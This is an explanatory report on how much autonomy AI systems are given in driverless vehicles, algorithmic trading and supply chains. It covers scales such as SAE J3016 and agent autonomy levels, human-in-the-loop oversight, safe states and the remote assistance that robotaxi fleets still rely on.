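# Autonomous AI in Vehicles, Trading and Supply Chains, and the Oversight It Needs

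## What does it mean to let an AI system operate with less human intervention?

Driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic, computer programs buy and sell shares on exchanges, and software orders new stock for shops and factories. Machines have done parts of this work for decades, but people now leave more of the decisions to them and rarely check individual decisions before they take effect. This makes companies faster and saves labour, but it also means an error may do damage before a person notices it.

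Three questions arise in each of these sectors. Where is human intervention shrinking, and where do people still do part of the work unseen? How can a regulator, a customer or the operating company assess how autonomous a system is? Which forms of oversight must remain, given what the system could damage? Engineers, lawyers and traders use the key terms differently, so this section defines them first.

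### Automation, autonomy and permission

An automated machine carries out a task that people have fixed in advance. For example, a warehouse program might order 500 boxes whenever stock falls below 100, using a trigger, quantity and supplier that someone chose. An autonomous machine selects the action itself. In a study of military systems, the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, defined an automated system as one that follows prescriptive rules without deviation. To be autonomous, a system must be able to compose and select among different courses of action to reach a goal, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. An autonomous warehouse program would forecast demand, compare suppliers' prices and delivery times, and decide for itself how much to order.

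The distinction is less clear in practice, and the Board itself conceded that no machine or person is strictly autonomous. It is more useful to treat autonomy as the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving each one. Plain automation also raises the problem of oversight. A trading program with fixed rules makes few choices, but it can send thousands of orders that no person has approved.

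Much of the recent interest concerns AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a company's order system. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found no standard definition of the term. It quotes OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which defines them by whether the language model directs its own steps and use of tools. Under both definitions, the user sets a goal and the agent decides how to reach it.

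That openness makes agents hard to check in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Thorough testing of multi-step behaviour also costs more than most companies can afford. In one fault the paper describes, an agent calls a real tool with incorrect parameters, and the error carries through the rest of the plan. A purchasing agent, for example, could order ten times the intended quantity and then book warehouse space for all of it.

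How much an AI system can do is separate from how much its owner permits it to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, point out that a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple, narrow task. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe two systems that their employer, ExxonMobil, deliberately runs below their technical ability. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could carry out the whole repair alone, but a person approves the consequential steps because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data systems downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is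 down the well. These are the company's own accounts and include no figures on errors avoided. Still, in both cases the company decided how much to permit, within the limits of the system's ability, by the damage a mistake could do. *Separating Capability from Permission* also lists a "self-running supply chain" as an example of the highest capability, but calls it debatable how many systems have reached that level.

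*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) holds that a system gains autonomy only if outside direction or oversight becomes less frequent or weaker. Several organisations have turned this trade-off between autonomy and oversight into numbered scales, which differ by sector.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, acts and takes in the result. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises the consequential act. In machine learning, people's responses are used for further training. A company that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these.

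*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes sorting arrangements for human involvement by cause and effect, based on what happens if the person does nothing.

When a human is in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. For example, a robotaxi waits at a junction until a remote worker confirms that it may cross, a trader approves each order that an algorithm proposes, and a buyer signs each purchase order that a stock-reordering agent drafts. A required signature is still a gate even when signing has become routine, but whether the signer would catch an error is a separate question that needs to be tested by experiment.

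With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. A robotaxi chooses its own route, but a person can redirect it. A trading algorithm sends orders while a trader watches the firm's positions and can cancel orders. A reordering agent sends its purchase orders at six o'clock, except any that a planner has already cancelled. That last case looks much like approval, and a product description could easily blur the two. But if the planner is off sick, the orders still go out, whereas under an approval rule they would not. Baum and Laux note that an influential older scale of automation treats the move from approval to veto as one more step on a continuum, although the person's role has changed in kind.

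A human out of the loop cannot intervene in time, though people may review the result later. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting software that borrows its definitions from earlier work, gives collision detection as an example and lists slow human reactions as one reason for leaving people out of the loop. Other examples are a robotaxi's emergency braking and a trading algorithm that replaces its prices within thousandths of a second. A reordering agent can also leave people out of the loop if its orders go straight into a supplier's automated dispatch system. A person would have had time to check the orders, but the two companies have removed the pause for review.

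One machine can combine all three arrangements. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs a person's confirmation to change lanes, chooses a route that a person can override, and brakes in an emergency on its own. Because the human's role differs from one decision to the next, it makes little sense to ask whether the car as a whole has a human in the loop.

Their example also shows that people can keep control over a decision that happens too fast for them to take part in. A person can set the distance at which the emergency brake triggers, study how the car behaves, and revise the setting. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control and count it as a form of being on the loop. In the more common usage, the person is out of the loop when the car brakes, even though they have limited beforehand what it may do.

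Human oversight includes more than a person watching a screen. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. They divide it into at least three layers. For a robotaxi fleet, the real-time layer would be the remote worker who responds to a vehicle in difficulty. The systemic layer would be the engineers who study a month of braking records and change the software, and the compliance layer would be the staff who enforce the conditions of the operating permit. A company can reduce the real-time layer and keep the other two. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it.

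### Four properties of high stakes

People usually say stakes are high when a mistake could be very bad. That describes only severity, which is the loss of life, money or services that one error can cause. Speed and reversibility matter as much for oversight. Speed is the time between the error and the harm, and it determines whether a person can step in at all. Reversibility is whether anyone can put things right afterwards, and how much that would take. Zheng and colleagues contrast code changed by an agent, which programmers can restore to an earlier version, with a command an agent has sent to a chemical plant, which nobody can take back.

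The fourth property is spread, the number of vehicles, orders or firms that the same error reaches. A human driver who misreads a police officer's hand signal affects one vehicle, while an error in shared software can affect every vehicle that runs it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that in November 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its robotaxis over problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Because the vehicles share software, Waymo could also deliver the remedy as a software update.

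The three sectors differ on each property, roughly as follows.

| Property | Driverless vehicles | Trading | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death or injury, usually of a few people in one crash | Financial loss, at worst the failure of a firm or a disorderly market | Mostly cost and shortages; danger to health if the goods are medicines or safety parts |
| Speed | Seconds or less | From fractions of a second to minutes | Hours to weeks |
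| Reversibility | None for serious injury | Partial: a firm can trade back out, often at a loss | Good until the goods leave the supplier, then costly |
| Spread | Every vehicle that runs the same software | Other firms, through the prices they all react to | Suppliers and customers along the chain, and every site that uses the same software |

Vehicles stand out because their errors can cause severe, irreversible harm, and trading systems because their errors happen quickly and can spread between competitors. Supply chains look mildest, mainly because they leave time to react, but that time helps only if someone is checking the system's decisions. A wrong forecast that takes three weeks to empty a shelf may also go unnoticed for three weeks, and by then it may have affected several more orders.

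The four properties also vary widely within each sector. A pension fund that adjusts its holdings once a quarter has more time to intervene than a firm that trades all day, and a late delivery of insulin can do more harm than a late delivery of garden chairs. The properties therefore describe a particular use of a system better than they describe an industry.

### The safe state, and why stopping can do harm

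Every one of these systems will eventually meet a fault or a situation it cannot handle. Engineers plan for this by defining a safe state, the condition a system should enter when it can no longer operate properly. A factory saw has a simple safe state, with the power cut and the blade stopped. But traffic, markets and supply chains keep moving when an autonomous system stops, so stopping can itself cause trouble.

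On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally request a "confirmation check" from a person before they proceed. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some of the delayed responses added to congestion on streets that were already jammed.

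Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of vehicles that stopped, so the size of the effect is unclear from its account. The mechanism is clear enough. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer vehicles, and they had worked in smaller outages. In the citywide power cut, many vehicles requested checks at the same time, and the requests had to queue for a human response. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives vehicles information about outages so that they can proceed "more decisively".

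According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the company's procedures treat each vehicle as independent. During the outage, Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Parking at the kerb is much safer than stopping in a live lane, but a car whose sensors have failed may not be able to drive there.

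The obvious way to stop a trading system is to cancel all its open orders. Consider a market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell a security so that others can trade at once. If its software starts making bad trades, withdrawing those offers prevents more of them, but the firm still holds its existing shares, whose value keeps changing while the system is off. Other traders may hardly notice the loss of one market maker. But if many withdraw together, for instance because their programs react to the same price swing, few orders remain and a modest sale can push the price down sharply.

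When a reordering agent stops, there may be no visible effect on the first day because the factory still has parts in stock. Once those run out, production and customer deliveries stop too. A better safe state might be to return to a fixed reorder rule, or to the last plan a person approved, while planners look for the fault. Either choice requires people who still know how to place the orders themselves and a realistic estimate of how long the stock will last. A furniture maker may get through a week without new orders, but a hospital pharmacy with three days' supply of a drug cannot.

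## How are levels of autonomy defined and assessed in the three sectors?

Engineers have rated autonomy on numbered scales since the 1970s. Driving now has one dominant scale, which regulators also use. Trading has legal categories but no scale of similar standing, while supply chains have several competing scales. Researchers have recently added scales for AI agents, which could in principle cover all three sectors. The scales measure different things, so the same number can describe very different systems.

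### The first scales

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT wrote a report on how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles. It listed ten levels for dividing a decision between them. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and one recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it acts on its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

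Approval at level 5 and a veto at level 6 are only one step apart on this list, although the first puts the person in the loop and the second on the loop. A single number also has to cover a whole task, whose parts may work differently. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split a task into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On a trading desk, for example, software may collect prices and calculate risks by itself, a person may choose what to buy, and software may then place the orders. Parasuraman and his colleagues urged more caution about automating the choice than the gathering of information, at least where a wrong choice would have serious consequences.

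### Driving: who steers, who watches and who takes over

The best-known scale comes from SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the vehicle industry. SAE first published its levels of driving automation in 2014, in standard J3016. The current edition dates from April 2021 and keeps the previous edition's six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021). The US Department of Transportation used the levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles, according to Truckinginfo's *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart*.

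The levels of driving automation differ in who or what does three jobs: controlling steering and speed, watching the road and responding to it, and providing the fallback when the system fails or reaches its limits.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | No sustained automation |
| 1 | Shared: the system handles either steering or speed | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
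| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system requests it | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could reasonably drive |

Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking may accompany driving automation at any level and do not raise a car's level. The largest change in the person's job comes between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over watching the road. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems." At Level 3 a person must still take over when the system requests it, while at Level 4 everyone on board may sleep. Božović (2026), in *If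 Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, places Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

A system at Levels 1 to 4 operates at that level only inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. A robotaxi's domain might include city streets by day and night but exclude snow. If a Level 4 robotaxi with this domain encounters snow, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is SAE's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. This is the driving industry's version of a safe state. The definition covers a stop in a live lane as well as one at the kerb, so a vehicle can meet it and still endanger other road users.

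An SAE level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do. SAE acknowledges in J3016 that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify a given system's level. The level also does not measure safety. A Level 4 vehicle with poor software may crash more often than a careful person driving an old car with no automation. Judging the vehicle's safety requires crash statistics and a safety case.

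A higher SAE level does not necessarily mean a more useful system. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes Level 3 systems that cost €6,000 to €7,000 and, until regulators recently raised the permitted speeds, worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Carmakers also sell systems that can drive hands-free on motorways and change lanes. They call these "Level 2+", a trade label that is not on SAE's scale. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. Liability is part of the reason. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards, which gives carmakers a financial reason to keep a capable system at Level 2 and leave responsibility with the driver.

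Critics argue that the numbers mislead buyers, who may think a car that steers itself needs no driver. SAE redrew its summary chart to make the levels clearer to consumers, according to SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019), but the chart helps only the drivers who see it. China's industry ministry has gone further by drafting a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай събира обществено мнение за нов национален стандарт*, a Bulgarian news report. The draft includes measures against misuse and stresses that drivers must stay engaged. The ministry plans to bring it into force on 1 January 2027.

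A more technical objection to Level 3 is that it relies on a person who has stopped watching the road to take over on request, perhaps within seconds. Defenders of the scale reply that J3016 classifies systems and does not recommend any of them. That is fair, but it does not make taking over any easier for the driver. SAE clarified the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 in the 2021 edition, according to SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’*.

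Critics also object that Level 4 covers both a shuttle on a closed campus and a robotaxi that serves a whole city. SAE intends people to state the level together with the operational design domain, but the number usually appears alone in advertisements and news reports.

The levels also give little indication of how much a vehicle relies on staff outside it. The 2021 edition added the terms remote assistance, in which a person gives advice or confirmation while the vehicle keeps control of the driving, and remote driving, in which a person operates the vehicle from elsewhere. But a vehicle that requests assistance ten times a day and one that requests it once a year can both be Level 4. In a best practice on training for this work, AVSC (2026), a consortium of companies that develop automated vehicles, describes remote assistance as an important function for supporting Level 4 and even Level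 5 vehicles. Vehicles at the highest levels may therefore still rely on remote staff, even though they need no driver. The scale may change again, since the catalogue entry for its international equivalent, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), lists the text as due for revision.

### Trading: legal categories in place of a ladder

Trading law mostly draws a line between algorithmic trading and everything else, and no trading regulator grades systems from 0 to 5. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, trading is algorithmic if a computer, with limited or no human intervention, automatically determines some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, or whether to place it at all. A system that only passes a finished order to an exchange does not count. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory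 body, similarly excludes systems that only route complete orders.

This threshold is low. A program that follows one fixed rule, such as selling when a price falls below €50, counts as algorithmic, just as an AI model that generates its own market predictions does. A regulator can infer from the category that a firm must have certain controls, but almost nothing about how much the program decides without human input.

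A more informative distinction is between algorithms that decide what to buy or sell and those that only carry out a decision someone has already made. An execution algorithm might receive an instruction to buy 200,000 shares by the end of the day and split it into small orders to avoid pushing up the price. When EU investment firms report a trade to regulators, they must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and, separately, for the execution. These two fields roughly match the choice and action functions described by Parasuraman and his colleagues. They can show that a person chose the shares and a machine bought them, but they don't record how closely anyone monitored the trade.

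EU law also has a category for high-frequency trading, which depends partly on how many messages a system sends. One test is an average of at least two messages a second in a single security on one trading venue. Because this test measures speed, a simple program can meet it, while an AI agent that manages a whole portfolio but trades twice a day would not.

### Supply chains and ships: one network, many owners

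Supply chain researchers have used both categories and ladders. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (2021) sorts automation by the complexity of the process. Its lowest category covers single processes, such as data entry or an online negotiation with a supplier. The next covers operations, such as coordinating production schedules and stock levels, and the highest covers tactical work, such as forming a new supply chain when a need arises. The categories describe how much of the business a decision affects, and equally sophisticated software can appear in any of them. The reach of a decision matters for oversight because an error in choosing suppliers spreads further than an error in one invoice.

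A later scale with seven levels is explicitly adapted from SAE's. At level 0 people do everything. At level 1 software performs separate functions and people connect them, and at level 2 it runs whole processes in sequence. At level 3 software runs and connects all the main processes, but people still make the decisions. At level 4 the software makes some decisions itself. For instance, it may restock before a surge in demand but leave the choice of supplier to a person. At level 5 it runs everything under defined conditions while people stay on call, and at level 6 it also handles unforeseen situations.

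The analogy with driving fails because a supply chain combines many systems with different owners. A supermarket may restock automatically while one of its growers takes orders by telephone. The scale's creators accept that a real supply chain may not always fit a single level. Their demonstration simulated an imaginary meat wholesaler, in which software agents chose suppliers and deliveries by simple fixed rules. The simulated system was therefore highly automated but had little autonomy.

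Industry uses the word "autonomous" even more loosely. Supply Chain Connect's *The Autonomous Supply Chain Continues to Come into Focus* reports that the World Economic Forum describes a path from digital to adaptive to autonomous supply chains. The business software company SAP says on its product page *Autonomous supply chain* that the term does not mean a network that runs entirely without people. Buyers of "autonomous" software therefore need to ask which decisions it makes.

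Ships, which carry most goods between continents, have their own scale. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, defined four degrees of autonomy for a review of its rules that began in 2018. A first-degree ship has automated processes and a crew ready to take control. People steer a second-degree ship from another location, with a crew still on board. A third-degree ship also has a remote operator but no crew. Only a fourth-degree ship has a system that makes decisions and acts on them by itself.

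The agency noted that one ship could operate at several degrees during a voyage, for example with a crew in port and without human control on the open sea. The middle degrees also combine where the people are with who makes the decisions, though these are separate matters. If autonomy means selecting one's own actions, an uncrewed ship that a captain steers from shore is less autonomous than a crewed ship whose computer picks the course.

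### Scales for AI agents

An AI agent may do research one day and buy supplies the next, so its developers cannot define levels by a particular job such as steering. Lassiter and Bent group the existing scales by whether they are based on how much of the task the agent performs, the agent's role for the user, or the user's own role. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* takes the first approach and adapts SAE's levels. At its fourth level, an agent performs all tasks alone in certain circumstances, much as a Level 4 car does inside its operational design domain.

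Feng and colleagues define levels of autonomy by the user's role, and they describe five roles. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning with the agent and can take over its work at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver responds only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise change what the agent does.

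To show that the user's role is a design choice, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent with the same model and tools at all five levels, and give it the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. As a collaborator, the user edits the plan and does the data analysis. When the user is an approver, the agent does nearly everything and asks only for things like a password or consent to the final format. Feng and colleagues also see a weakness in the approver role. The agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to require consent, and a bored approver may agree without reading.

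Under one proposal, an independent body would issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. A new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate. If a purchasing agent gained access to a payment system, for example, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

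Zheng and colleagues, whose employer gives its own agents less autonomy than they are technically capable of, object that the five roles provide no way to assess what an agent can do or the possible consequences of its mistakes. They also criticise analogies with SAE's levels for merging ability and permission into one number, and propose two scales instead.

| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Permission: what it may do |
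|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return results on request | Perform a single task when a person calls on it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with a decision | Advise, while a person acts |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task a person has set | Act under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Act within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Act under policies that people set in advance |

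An organisation first rates the agent's capability, which sets the maximum permission level. It then assesses the risk at a proposed permission level and lowers the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, developers must redesign the system. The company's tool for repairing drilling data has capability level 4 and permission level 3, and its adviser for oilfield engineers has capability level 3 and permission level 2. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at permission levels 1 to 3.

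The two scales together show the company's choice, which a single number does not. But permission level 3 groups together actions that need approval, actions that staff can reverse, and actions with some other safeguard against harm. An agent that waits for approval and one that acts first but can be corrected afterwards could both receive a 3, so the scale does not clearly distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop.

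The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. Kommersant sums up SAE Level 4 as "mind off" because the occupant need not pay attention, while Zheng and colleagues describe their permission level 4 as "mind on" because people still set the goals and remain available for problems. A contract or law that refers to "Level 4 autonomy" without naming the scale could mean either.

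### What an assessor can measure

Regulators and customers can observe how a system operates instead of relying on its label. For cars, the most familiar measure is the disengagement rate, the number of times per mile that automated driving ends because of a failure or a need for the person on board to take over for safety. California's Department of Motor Vehicles made this measure well known by requiring companies with test permits to report disengagements every year.

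The disengagement rate depends heavily on where the cars drive. Suppose a company's cars disengage five times per 10,000 miles in a city centre and once per 10,000 miles on motorways. If the company splits its mileage evenly between the two, it reports three disengagements per 10,000 miles. If it moves 90% of its driving to motorways, the figure falls to 1.4, although the software has not improved. Companies also have to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and a cautious test driver takes over more often than an inattentive one. A vehicle with nobody at the wheel may have no disengagements to report, because it requests help from remote staff instead.

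Those requests make up a separate intervention rate, but an average doesn't show when they arrive. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the trouble came from many Waymo vehicles requesting confirmation at once. A fleet with a very low yearly average could face the same backlog of requests, so an assessor would learn more from the rate in the busiest hour.

For agents that place orders or manage stock, assessors can count the share of actions taken without approval. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, turned this idea into a score for supply chains, because they found that existing levels rely on subjective judgement and cannot track changes over time. They record an agent's tasks and calculate two rates:

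- Initiative rate (IR) = tasks the agent created itself ÷ all tasks
- Consultation rate (CR) = tasks on which the agent consulted someone ÷ all tasks

The autonomy score is w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR), where the weights add up to 1. An organisation that cares most about human control would give more weight to the second term. Software can log the tasks automatically, so a manager can monitor the score while the agent works. This is useful because an agent may behave differently in use than it did in development.

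Agents that differ in important ways can get the same score. With equal weights, an agent that creates half its tasks and consults nobody scores 0.75, as does one that creates 90% of its tasks and consults someone on 40% of them. The consultation rate also depends on how finely the agent divides its work. If a purchase counts as one task and needs approval, the rate is 100%, but if the agent splits it into ten steps and only one needs approval, the rate is 10%. The rate doesn't reflect how much money each task involves, either. A reordering agent may send 980 of 1,000 orders without approval, yet a person may still control most of the spending if the other 20 are the large ones.

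Trumpler and colleagues tested their score in the beer distribution game, a classic simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order from one another with delays. Language models ran all four companies for ten weeks. Each unit in stock cost €1 a week, and each unit of unmet demand cost €2. The researchers told one company's agent to treat its user as having one of the five roles, from operator to observer, while the other three agents treated their users as consultants. They ran each setting 12 times, for a total of 240 runs.

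The link between autonomy and cost was weak and depended on the company's position. Higher autonomy scores went with lower costs at the distributor and higher costs at the retailer, while the factory and the wholesaler showed no statistically clear effect. The researchers suggest that companies far from the customer face more uncertainty and gain more from an agent's initiative. However, the simulated user approved every request, so consultation could never correct a bad order. The experiment therefore shows how agents behave with different instructions, but not what human review contributes. The instructions also controlled autonomy only loosely. The researchers spread them evenly over the five roles, but the scores clustered near the top, with a mean of 0.83.

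A third measure is how long a system runs unattended. It follows a common definition in robotics, which Feng and colleagues cite, of autonomy as the ability to work for a long period without a human operator. But running time also depends on the task and the conditions. A thermostat can run by itself for years because its task is simple, and a reordering agent may run for a month without intervention during steady sales but need help daily during a promotion. Poorly monitored systems can also score higher, because staff don't step in to correct errors they haven't noticed.

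Feng and colleagues propose a more controlled test, called an assisted evaluation. Testers set a required success rate and first let the agent work without help. If it falls short, they repeat the test with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also advises, and so on. The least help the agent needs to reach the required rate determines its level. The method requires a lot of testing, because an agent at the lowest level may need five rounds. It also makes the level depend partly on the agent's ability. An agent that asks for approval but carries on when nobody answers could pass the first round and count as fully autonomous, even if its owner never intends to run it without a user's help.

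### Three systems on the five-role scale

A robotaxi is hard to place because several people deal with it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the passenger. The passenger chooses a destination and may end the trip early but does not steer, which makes the passenger close to an observer. At a dark junction, however, a remote worker confirms that the car may cross, and so acts as an approver without having requested anything. When the car brakes for a child a moment later, nobody has a role. The trip passes through different levels within a minute, while the car stays at SAE Level 4 throughout. The observer's emergency off-switch is also a poor fit because stopping in traffic is not always safe.

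The execution algorithm with 200,000 shares to buy places its small orders without requesting the trader's approval, which matches the observer role. However, the trader can also pause the algorithm, lower the maximum price or cancel what remains, while an observer can only shut everything down. The ability to pause and redirect belongs to the consultant role, two levels lower, but the algorithm does not request input from anyone. The scale assumes that people intervene less on their own initiative when an agent requests less from them, and that assumption does not hold for execution algorithms. An observer-level rating would also be easy to misread, since the algorithm cannot choose which shares to buy.

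Suppose a buyer must sign any order above €5,000 from the reordering agent, while smaller orders go out at six o'clock unless a planner cancels them. The buyer is clearly an approver. The planner fits no role well, because a veto gives less control than an approver has but more than an observer has. Sheridan and Verplank's list fits this case better, putting large orders at level 5 and small ones at level 6. Neither scale accounts for the €5,000 limit. If the company raised it to €50,000, the roles and levels would stay the same, but the agent could commit ten times as much money in one order without a signature.

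## Where do vehicles drive without a human driver, and what do remote staff still do?

By late 2026, driverless robotaxis carried passengers in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas and several large Chinese cities. Driverless trucks also haul freight in Texas, on a much smaller scale. All these fleets still depend on people. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how their remote staff help vehicles. All seven, including the driverless truck developer Aurora (2026), described the work in letters, some in detail. None disclosed how often its vehicles need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Markey's office.

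### Robotaxis and trucks in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 vehicles in six cities and provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week. On 1 September it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, which brought it to 13 metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Bloomberg estimates relayed in that blog post put more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver. In late October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (650 km²) of coverage in five areas it already served (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

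Waymo's fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars by then, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The article cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Semafor relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans, so these targets are less certain than the current fleet size.

California collects trip data from robotaxi companies. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. An empty car can still block a street or need help, so the company has to support more driving than trip counts alone show.

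Tesla's figures need more care because the company both sells driver assistance to car owners and runs a robotaxi service. The system in customers' cars is called "Full Self-Driving" but requires constant human supervision, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out. The robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat of every car. In January 2026, Tesla began running a few of the cars without monitors, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. Observers also saw a chase car following the unmonitored vehicles. Yet in its March 2026 letter to Markey, Tesla wrote that it had operated a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025, which includes the months when every car had a monitor.

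Tesla's service without monitors has since spread. In August 2026 a crowdsourced count found 54 such cars in Austin (Bonk, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026), while Waymo had more than 300 cars there. By November Tesla offered rides with no monitor aboard in seven cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026, in Chinese). In Austin and Dallas the fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026). Tesla announced on 3 September that its robotaxis had driven one million miles unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). Waymo's fleet drove more than four million miles a week in February, a rate that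 would match Tesla's total in less than two days.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its own vehicle without a steering wheel. It began offering free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and operates under a federal exemption for demonstrations. Motional typically still had a person on board to supervise when Markey's office compared the companies in 2026.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide each reported roughly 1,000 robotaxis around the end of that year. These company figures are not directly comparable with Waymo's October 2026 fleet because they are about a year older and some of the vehicles may have had human monitors on board.

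Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora said the observer would not drive. In its February 2026 letter, Aurora described round-the-clock driverless operations but did not say how many trucks were involved.

### How a vehicle asks for help

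The vehicle usually requests remote assistance itself. Suppose a van is blocking a Waymo robotaxi's lane while a road worker waves traffic around it. If the car's software cannot determine whether to wait or cross the centre line, it sends a request, which Waymo's system passes to an available staff member certified for that type of question. The staff member looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path around the van. The car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. The staff member is then free to take the next request from any car.

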